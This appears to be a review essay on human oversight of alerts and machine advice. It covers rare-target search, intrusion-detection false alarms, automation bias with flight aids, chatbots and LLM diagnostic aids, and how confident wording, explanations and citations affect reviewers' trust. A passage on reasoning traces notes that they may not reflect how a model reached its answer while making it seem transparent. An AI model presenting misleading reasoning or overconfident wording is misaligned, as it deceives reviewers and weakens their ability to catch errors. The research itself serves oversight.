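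Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often saw the target but had already pressed the "no target" key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects in 1,400 displays. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next display. The table shows how many tools each group missed, and how often the group that could not reverse answers reported a tool that was not there.

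| Displays with a tool | Missed, no key | Missed, before using the key | Missed, after using the key | False alarms, no key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 0.70% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% | 0.22% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% | 0.06% |

When tools were rarest, people who had the key corrected nearly two-thirds of their misses. They got no feedback, so they must have noticed their mistakes themselves.

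This complicates the usual distinction between sensitivity and criterion. For people without the key, d' calculated from the averages is about 3.7 at all three levels of rarity, which suggests that they demanded more evidence as tools became rarer but were just as able to recognise them. Yet the corrections show that many people had enough evidence and pressed the wrong key. The calculation cannot distinguish a hasty response from a deliberate decision to require more evidence.

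In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people who could correct themselves still missed 4% of common tools and 10% of rare ones. With ten people in the group, the difference could easily be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to confirm. The data are therefore too weak to support Fleck and Mitroff's conclusion that rarity has no effect on misses when people can correct themselves.

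Other experiments suggest that haste explains only some of the misses. Wolfe and colleagues later penalised people for answering too fast, but miss rates stayed relatively high. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects in each display when targets are rare, and a correction key cannot help them if they never looked at the target.

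People also miss rare targets partly because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing these misses, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets. These bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if people had relaxed their criterion.

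Rarity does not increase misses in every task. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, possibly because the lesions were fairly easy to find.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US nuclear security agency, tested base rates closer to those that guards face. *Physical Security Operators and Cognitive Science*, a 2018 presentation by Speed, Wooy and colleagues, describes how 58 people searched for a letter T in 1,000 displays, with up to seven seconds for each. Depending on the group, 500, 100, 10 or one of the displays contained a T, and the last display always did. In the group with only one T, one of the 14 people found it.

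Nobody in the group that saw 100 Ts found the final one either, and Speed and colleagues had no explanation. People who saw a T in half of the displays still detected only about half of the Ts, and they raised few false alarms. They were strongly inclined to answer "no target" even though targets were common, so rarity cannot be the only reason. The final T also appeared after about two hours of searching, so fatigue may have contributed in every group.

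The Sandia team then tried a more realistic version, in which people watched simulated alarms at a fenced facility and decided whether an attacker or something harmless, such as a bird, had caused each one. The researchers wanted security professionals but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff (Speed, Wheeler and colleagues, 2021, *Characterizing Human Performance*). The attackers were also too easy to spot. Participants' readiness to answer "no threat" still varied with how rare attacks were, roughly as the researchers expected, but with only 12 participants, the study is weak evidence.

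### When most alarms are false

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alarms affect the people who judge them. They asked 52 volunteers, mostly students, to act as junior analysts. Each alarm showed that one user had logged in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins, such as Seattle and then Moscow less than two hours later. Someone might have stolen the user's password, or the user might have been using a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another place.

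The volunteers had a written guide with typical travel times and advice on what to look for. They escalated or dismissed 50 alarms without learning whether they were right. Of these alarms, 25 were real in one group and 7 in the other. Layman and Roden describe these as false alarm rates of 50% and 86%, meaning the share of alarms that were harmless, not the share of harmless alarms that volunteers escalated.

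The largest difference was in precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real. Median precision was 80% in the 50% group and 33% in the 86% group. Precision falls when a smaller share of alarms are real, even if people judge each alarm the same way, so this difference alone does not show that false alarms made people worse at the job.

Suppose a reviewer escalates 80% of real alarms and 30% of harmless ones. If 50 of every 100 alarms are real, she escalates 40 real alarms and 15 harmless ones, so her precision is 40 ÷ 55, or 73%. If only 14 are real, she escalates about 11 real alarms and 26 harmless ones, and her precision drops to 30% even though she escalates each kind of alarm at the same rate as before. This is close to the drop that Layman and Roden measured.

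On average, people in the 50% group escalated 78% of real alarms and judged 75% of all alarms correctly. Those in the 86% group escalated 69% of real alarms and judged 76% of all alarms correctly. These averages imply that the 50% group escalated about 28% of harmless alarms and the 86% group about 23%. The 86% group sent more harmless alarms to the imaginary senior analyst, about ten per person compared with seven, because they received more of them. They were, if anything, slightly less willing to escalate any given harmless alarm.

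One participant in the 86% group reported escalating many doubtful alarms so that no threat would go unnoticed. Layman and Roden offer this as one explanation for the low precision, but it may be true only of that participant and doesn't describe the group. The d' values calculated from the averages differ only slightly, at about 1.4 for the 50% group and 1.2 for the 86% group. The difference in hits was not statistically significant, and with only seven real alarms, each miss lowered a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points.

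The hit rates have a more serious problem. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), a master's thesis, appears to describe the same experiment as the 2023 paper, since the average times for both groups are identical in the two texts. But the thesis counts only two of the alarms in the mostly false group as real. The table compares the group averages under the two ways of scoring. The last column gives the share of harmless alarms that people escalated, which for the 2023 paper comes from the calculation above.

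| Scoring | Real alarms out of 50 | Real alarms escalated | Harmless alarms escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 thesis | 25 | 84% | 32% |
| 2019 thesis | 2 | 98% | 26% |
| 2023 paper | 25 | 78% | 28% |
| 2023 paper | 7 | 69% | 23% |

People who saw mostly false alarms caught more attacks under the thesis's scoring but fewer, though not significantly, under the paper's. So whether false alarms helped or harmed detection depends on how the researchers labelled a few cases, and one of the two real alarms in the thesis was deliberately obvious. People who saw more false alarms did not escalate a larger share of them under either scoring.

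The group with mostly false alarms also took about 40% longer, which Layman and Roden attribute to the effort of checking an unreliable system or to having seen too few real alarms to recognise one quickly. Recruitment could also explain the difference. The paper describes the assignment as random, but Roden reports that he accidentally put all 20 students from one class into the 50% group. Most of the people who had volunteered outside class were in the other group, and they worked more slowly than the students.

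False alarms may impair detection more at higher rates than Layman and Roden tested. They cite an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock (2018) in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless. They also cite Dutt and colleagues (2012), who trained people on sets of alarms in which either 52% or 12% were real and then tested everyone on the same mixture. Those trained on the 52% set identified more of the real alarms and mistook fewer false ones for real. Analysts who rarely see attacks may therefore not learn to recognize them.

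What people know about an alarm system also affects how they respond to it. In other experiments that Layman and Roden review, people who heard that a system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time complied with its alarms about that often. When they could not check individual alarms, they tended to accept or ignore all of them. Layman and Roden did not tell their volunteers how reliable the alarms were and gave them a guide for checking each one, which may be why the two groups behaved so similarly.

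### Does the number of decisions matter?

"Decision fatigue" is the idea that each decision uses something up, so that people decide worse after many of them. To test it, researchers have to separate the effect of the number of decisions from the effects of time on task, pace and what people have learned about the base rate. None of the experiments above was designed to do this, but two allow a rough comparison.

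Half of Fleck and Mitroff's participants began with the 1,000 displays in which tools were rare, and the other half ended with them. The order had no systematic effect. If making a thousand quick decisions had tired people, those who began with them should have done worse on the remaining displays. However, the program prompted participants to take a break after every 200 displays, which may have kept fatigue from building up.

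Pace and the rarity of matches explain the results of Sawyer and colleagues' experiment better than the total number of decisions does. People at the faster pace had judged as many changes after 20 minutes as those at the slower pace had after 40, but the faster groups were already missing more in the first ten minutes, before they had judged many changes. When a fifth of the changes contained a match, people at the faster pace judged 640 changes without any decline.

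Layman and Roden found that participants spent less time on each alarm as the experiment went on. They suggest that participants had either learned the task or become tired. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing whether accuracy fell as decisions became faster.

### Short tasks and student volunteers

The longest of these sessions lasted about two hours, and Layman and Roden's volunteers finished their alarms in 14 to 19 minutes on average. None of the experiments followed people through a run of night shifts or measured how they responded to a rule that had produced false alerts for months, so they provide little evidence about alert fatigue in the strict sense.

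The base rates are also far too high, though for a practical reason. If a researcher used the rate of about 1 in 10,000 that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite for one SOC, about 90% of participants would see no attack in a session of 1,000 alerts. Measuring a hit rate with any precision would then take thousands of people.

Layman and Roden argue that their volunteers may resemble first-line analysts, since many centres give this work to novices. But only one of the 52 answered all seven of Roden's basic networking questions correctly, and only two had experience in security. Roden notes that these two had much higher precision than most other participants and attributes this to experience. However, both were in the group where half of the alarms were real, and nearly everyone in that group had higher precision.

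Professional experience does not reliably stop people from missing more targets when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large radiology study that found no significant effect of rarity on accuracy. They also point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 a day, so they have less reason to answer out of habit. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare.

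Results about criterion are probably the hardest to transfer from students to professionals, because a criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Layman and Roden's volunteers received course credit or a chance to win a gift card regardless of how well they did. They could escalate a doubtful alarm without waking a colleague or irritating a customer, and they risked no blame if they dismissed a real one.

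## Experiments on accepting machine advice

Researchers measure how a machine's advice affects people's judgement by comparing people's accuracy when they work alone, with correct advice and with wrong advice. They count the rise in accuracy with correct advice as the benefit and the fall with wrong advice as the harm.

Researchers need a group that works without the tool because someone who agrees with a wrong answer might have given it anyway. Suppose 40 of 100 analysts would close an alert about a real attack without help, and 70 of 100 close it when a tool labels it harmless. The tool's label accounts for only 30 of those 70 closures.

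### Silent and mistaken flight computers

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail. Each of 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Over eight short flights, they had to press a button in response to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right.

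The aid gave no alert for six of the events. Students who had the aid missed 41% of these events, while students without it missed 3%. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 65% of the time. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six wrong instructions, and one followed none.

These students underestimated the aid, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. A reviewer may therefore know that a tool makes mistakes and still fail to catch them.

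In Skitka's 1999 paper, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and students without it to about 84, because the aid was right about 88 of them. The abstract states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, which is true of the 12 events where the aid failed.

In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second person would help. In half of the sessions a pilot worked alone, and in the other half a pilot and a co-pilot were both responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors as the individuals, although the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work on. Neither telling students that they must verify every instruction nor adding the word "Verify" to each one made a reliable difference. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed 2.6 of six wrong instructions on average,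 compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed as many events when the aid was silent. The reduction in wrong instructions followed partly contradicts *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, yet they said in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

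Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing expected cues that had not been there. Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School tested whether people follow a chatbot's wrong answers in the same way. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

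In the first experiment, 238 of the 359 participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. These participants consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time.

The table shows the share of puzzles that people solved in this experiment and in a later one with 450 participants. Some participants in the later experiment received money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The advice columns include puzzles on which people chose not to consult the chatbot.

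| Condition | Alone | Correct advice available | Wrong advice available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Later experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Later experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, correct advice raised accuracy by about 25 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by about 14. The finding that 80% of people followed wrong answers therefore overstates the harm. Of every ten people who received a wrong answer, about eight followed it. If wrong advice affected only the people who consulted the chatbot, and they were as good at the puzzles as everyone else, about five of those eight would have been wrong anyway, and the other three were wrong because of the advice.

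Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of their own reasoning. They say it goes further than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. The accuracy figures can't show that deliberation stopped, because someone could have read the chatbot's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing, especially since the wrong answer was the one that comes to mind first.

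Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed it less often.

Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce cognitive surrender. Participants who received both rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for those who received neither. However, they were much better at solving the puzzles alone, so they had more correct answers to lose. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 19 points relative to working alone, compared with about 12 points for the others.

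The experiment also can't separate the effect of money from the effect of feedback, which let participants learn how often the chatbot was wrong. An analyst who closes alerts on a tool's advice seldom gets that information.

### Workload, time pressure and fatigue

Having several things to do at once can make people worse at catching a machine's failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. They steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

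After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied. This supports the theory that complacency arises when other tasks compete for attention. Some people in the constant condition had a system with low reliability, so consistent performance may be enough to make people complacent, even when the machine is unreliable.

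Shaw and Nave expected time pressure to make people rely more on the chatbot. They gave 228 people 30 seconds for each puzzle and let another 257 take as long as they liked. Those under time pressure consulted the chatbot on 50% of puzzles, compared with 54% for the others, and followed the wrong answers it gave them 72% of the time, compared with 75%. The experiment provides no evidence that time pressure increases automation bias.

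People solved fewer puzzles under time pressure, but not because they accepted more wrong advice. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when people worked alone and when correct advice was available, and by 11.3 points when wrong advice was available. If time pressure had made people more likely to accept wrong advice, the drop should have been largest when the advice was wrong.

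The result may not apply to a busy SOC. Typing a question to a chatbot takes time, so people with only 30 seconds have a reason not to use it. A tool that labels alerts has already given its answer when the analyst opens one, and accepting that answer is the fastest way to finish. The experiment also counted late answers as incorrect. If Shaw and Nave also counted them as not following the advice, people who answered in time could have been more willing to follow it than the result suggests.

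None of these experiments kept participants awake overnight or compared the start of a shift with its end. Researchers still sometimes treat the effect of fatigue as known. For example, a trial registration reproduced by MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, includes time constraints and "cognitive fatigue during extended shifts" among the factors that can worsen automation bias in medicine. The trial gave physicians wrong AI advice but did not vary how tired they were or how much time they had.

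Tired reviewers may well check a machine's advice less, but a reviewer who knows she is tired might distrust her own judgement and check more carefully. To test this, an experiment would have to give rested and tired reviewers the same mixture of correct and wrong advice, and also test both groups without advice. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a general loss of accuracy for greater reliance on the machine.

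### Physicians and wrong advice from language models

The trial in that registration is one of the few to give professionals deliberately wrong advice from an LLM. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases.

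About 70% of participants in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored the quality of each diagnosis and the reasoning behind it. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 85%, and their first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases. Those given some wrong advice averaged 73%, and their first choice was correct in 76.1% of cases.

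No group worked without the model, so part of this gap may reflect a lost benefit rather than harm. For example, if physicians working alone would have scored 79%, correct advice raised scores by six points and the mixture of correct and wrong advice lowered them by six. If they would have scored 73%, the errors only removed the benefit of fully correct advice. All the physicians had taken a course on AI, so the trial shows that the course does not prevent the problem, but it cannot show whether the course reduces it.

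Qazi and colleagues later ran a similar trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, described in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Every physician received recommendations with errors in three of six cases, and some also saw a cue about how accurate each recommendation was likely to be. Because all the physicians received wrong advice, the trial can test whether the cue helps but cannot measure the harm of the advice itself.

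In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured how physicians performed alone but did not plant any errors. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first recorded an answer without help, then saw one from CORA, an LLM system that cites medical sources, and could change their own.

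Seeing CORA's answers raised physicians' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their choices depended heavily on whether the cited sources appeared to support CORA's answer.

Every physician answered alone first, so seeing the question a second time may also have changed some answers. By subtraction, six of the 23 harmful changes happened when CORA's answer was right. This is slight evidence of such an effect, because those physicians could not simply have been following wrong advice.

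### Rejecting good advice

In the other 17 harmful changes, a physician abandoned a right answer after seeing a wrong one from CORA. Failing to take correct advice was much more common. It happened in 61 of the 171 decisions in which the physician was wrong and CORA was right.

CORA's answers were right in about 87.5% of all decisions (calculated from Chanda and colleagues' figures). The physicians would therefore have scored higher by copying every answer than they did by using their judgement. Copying every answer would be a poor rule for a clinic, where cases are messier than examination questions, but the result shows that scepticism can also lead to errors.

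Other medical trials suggest that good advice can go unused. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the physicians' reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly by itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians improved when they worked with an AI system, but the trial did not show that they did better than the system alone.

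The physicians may have distrusted the advice or not known what to ask. Psychologists call people's reluctance to use an algorithm, particularly after seeing it make a mistake, "algorithm aversion". Shaw and Nave cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and colleagues on this reaction to errors.

Disuse is the broader term for not using a machine that would help, whatever the reason. Parasuraman and Riley's review *Humans and Automation* names false alarms as a common cause. These alarms often occur because designers neglect the base rate of the event being detected, the problem Axelsson described for intrusion detection.

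Ignoring a machine's advice can be reasonable when the machine is often wrong. In Shaw and Nave's experiment on time pressure, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never. Those of the 170 who had unlimited time solved 51.5% of the puzzles. Participants who used the chatbot more often solved 80.0% when it was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which averages about 50%. The chatbot was right only about half the time, so avoiding it did not lower scores. If it had been right 90% of the time, the regular users would have done much better, assuming they responded to its answers in the same way.

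These experiments suggest that people accept wrong advice most readily when they are busy with something else or when the wrong answer looks right at first glance. They are more likely to reject good advice after seeing the machine make mistakes. People may also be harder to sway once they have committed to an answer, which could explain some of the 61 rejections in Chanda and colleagues' study. Expertise might explain some too, since specialists often have good grounds for preferring their own answers, but the pilots' response to the false fire message shows that expertise does not reliably protect against wrong advice.

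An analyst could show both tendencies towards the same tool, ignoring its alarms while still assuming that a machine it has not flagged is safe. Each false alarm takes up her time and gives her a reason to discount the next one. When the tool misses an attack, she usually doesn't find out, so she has no comparable reason to doubt it when it raises no alarm.

### When the benefit outweighs the harm

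Whether advice helps on average depends on how often it is right. If r is the share of advice that is right, G the gain in accuracy from correct advice and H the loss from wrong advice, then

average change in accuracy = r × G − (1 − r) × H.

The advice helps on average when r is greater than H ÷ (G + H). The table applies this break-even point to the experiments that have an unaided baseline. The gains and losses are in percentage points, calculated from the published figures.

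| Experiment | Gain (G) | Loss (H) | Break-even share right | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, students with a flight aid | 13 | 52 | 80% | 88% |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 25 | 14 | 36% | about 50% |
| Shaw and Nave, reward and feedback | 17 | 19 | 53% | about 50% |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians | 16 | 18 | 53% | 88% |

The flight aid had to be right much more often than the chatbot to break even, because without it the students correctly handled nearly all of the events on which it failed. A wrong instruction or a misleading silence could therefore cause many errors. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who worked alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so wrong advice could spoil fewer correct answers. People with reward and feedback got only about 36% wrong when they worked alone, so wrong advice could spoil more of their answers and their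 break-even share was higher. A skilled reviewer therefore tends to gain less from correct advice and lose more from wrong advice than a novice does.

The 80% figure for the flight aid is probably too high. When the aid was silent, Skitka counted any button press as noticing the event, even the wrong one, whereas ordinary events required a correct response. This looser scoring makes the students without the aid look better on the events where the aid failed.

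A low rate of harm can also reflect good advice more than careful checking. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists diagnosed cases with and without an AI model. They adopted a wrong answer from the model, and lost accuracy as a result, in only 12 of 5,264 observations (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, so this happened in about one in ten of the cases where it could have.

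In a security operations centre, average accuracy is a poor measure of a tool. If one alert in 10,000 is an attack, a tool that labels every alert harmless is right 99.99% of the time but misses every attack. The centre should count only the attacks when it compares benefit and harm.

Suppose an analyst detects 73% of attacks alone. She then gets a tool that flags 60% of them. She detects 95% of the attacks it flags, but only 40% of those it labels harmless, because she looks at them less closely. In total she detects

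0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.73,

or 73%, the same as before. The tool may save her time, but it has not improved detection.

If a better tool flags 90% of attacks, an analyst could detect as few as 10% of the ones it misses and still find 86.5% overall. This assumes that attackers don't adapt. If an intruder learns which methods the tool misses and uses only those, the analyst would detect 10% of his attacks, compared with perhaps 73% if she had never had the tool.

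## Experiments on confident wording, explanations and opaque systems

People who review AI output rarely know how likely a particular answer is to be wrong, so they have to judge from the answer's wording and any explanation that comes with it.

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a tool attaches a confidence of 95% to some of its answers, but only 75% of them are right. A reviewer who believes the number expects one error in 20 and gets one in four, so she will probably check too few of these answers.

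To measure calibration, researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. If the tool gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 24 are right, its calibration error is

0.60 × |0.95 − 0.75| + 0.40 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.12.

The tool would be perfectly calibrated if it attached 69% to every answer, since 69 of the 100 are right, but the reviewer couldn't use those scores to decide which answers to check first. For that, confidence has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which researchers call discrimination. They often measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This is 0.5 if confidence is assigned at random and 1 if discrimination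 is perfect.

### What models' probabilities show and what readers believe

LLMs usually answer without giving a percentage, and "confidence" can then mean three things. The model's internal confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which software can sometimes read but users normally don't see. Expressed confidence is how sure the wording sounds. The reader's confidence is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is right. A model can assign a low probability to an answer and still produce a paragraph that sounds certain.

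*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in them. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, scoring 0.75 to 0.78. Readers scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the useful information in the models' probabilities about which answers were wrong.

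Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers included similar numbers of questions at different levels of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers who expected the models to do as well as on more typical questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

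In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations shown to another 179 people. Readers were most confident in answers that began with a phrase like "I am sure" and least confident in those that began with "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made readers more confident, but did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with answers of about nine words that gave no reasons.

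Since readers respond to expressions of doubt, developers could match the wording to the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings from cases where the wording happened to match. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which did not become more accurate. Most knew too little about the subjects to find the right answer, even when they had reason to doubt the model's. An analyst who knows her network could do more with the same warning, because she could investigate the doubtful cases herself.

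Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why models produce overconfident explanations. One is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people tend to prefer long, detailed answers. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable next words may be ones that support it. The experiments tested neither reason, and all three models are now old.

### Judging an answer without its evidence

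Suppose a tool closes an alert with the note "routine administrative activity" and shows no log entries. To check that explanation, an analyst would have to repeat the investigation, and she may not have access to the same records.

She is therefore likely to fall back on what she can see or remember, such as how fluent the note is, how often the tool has been right, or its maker's reputation. Fluency is a poor guide. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes earlier research in which people trusted answers more when they were wordy or had visual cues, and often judged them by surface plausibility.

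The tool's past success is a better guide, but only to its average error rate, so it can help the analyst decide how many closures to check but not which ones. A good record may also make her less attentive. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments on AI assistance. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their deliberation, and this reliance later made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures for the size of the effect.

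Reputation can influence people too. Spatola reports that advice from an outside expert changed people's decisions and their confidence in them, and that human experts had more influence than algorithms. An analyst might therefore give an AI-written note more weight if it appears under a senior colleague's name, although the experiments did not test this.

### Displayed reasoning and citations

Many current models produce a reasoning trace, a long text that precedes the answer. The trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, even though it makes the system seem less opaque. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether traces and other explanations help people spot wrong answers.

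The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science but were expected to struggle with the problems, which came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers, and the other four also saw, respectively, the full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it.

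The table shows how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. The last column gives each group's sensitivity (d'), calculated from these rates by counting accepted right answers as hits and accepted wrong answers as false alarms.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
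| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a trace accepted more right answers than people who saw no explanation, but almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Measured by d', which reflects how well people told right answers from wrong ones, traces helped about as much as arguments for and against. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments make people accept more right and wrong answers alike, but their figures do not support this for traces.

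Acceptance of wrong answers rose by only about four percentage points with the one-sided argument and fell by seven points with two-sided arguments. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

When people found a trace helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong. When they found the trace unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of answers, and 67% of their judgements overall were correct, compared with 56% when they found it helpful. A trace that seems helpful is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, though one that seems unhelpful may be a useful warning.

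Users of most leading commercial models don't see the full trace. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. In the researchers' experiment, summaries helped less than full traces, but the groups were too small to tell whether the difference was real.

Citations give a reader something outside the model's text to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. According to the paper, junk sources or broken links presumably would not help.

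Many people never open the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), 83 of the 197 participants who saw citations (42%) checked at least one. Those who checked more citations trusted the answers less. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, or what they found may have made them sceptical. Some of the citations were random, and people who checked these trusted the answers no more than answers without any citations. Opening a citation can therefore help a reader spot a bad answer.

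### When explanations make checking cheaper

Explanations did not help much in an influential set of experiments with 1,626 people. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative and answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Everyone who worked with an AI system saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

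On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. Accuracy was 89% for people who saw the system's recommendations and confidence scores, and 88% for those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. People who saw an explanation of the recommended answer tended to do better when the recommendation was right. When it was wrong, they did worse on the beer reviews and logic questions but better on the book reviews.

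Bansal and colleagues suggest that many of the system's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. The explanations for the logic questions were more like an LLM's. The researchers wrote a supporting argument for every option, including the wrong ones, in the same tone and at a similar length, so a reader could not tell from the style which argument supported the right answer.

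The researchers also tried showing the argument for the second most likely answer whenever the system's confidence was low. This made people less likely to follow doubtful recommendations, but it did not significantly improve their accuracy. To benefit from doubting a recommendation, people also had to find the right answer themselves, which the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment also found difficult.

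The confidence scores were a demanding standard for explanations to beat, because for the reviews Bansal and colleagues had corrected the scores to match the system's accuracy more closely. An LLM's confident tone hasn't been corrected this way, so these results don't suggest that it would work as well as a score.

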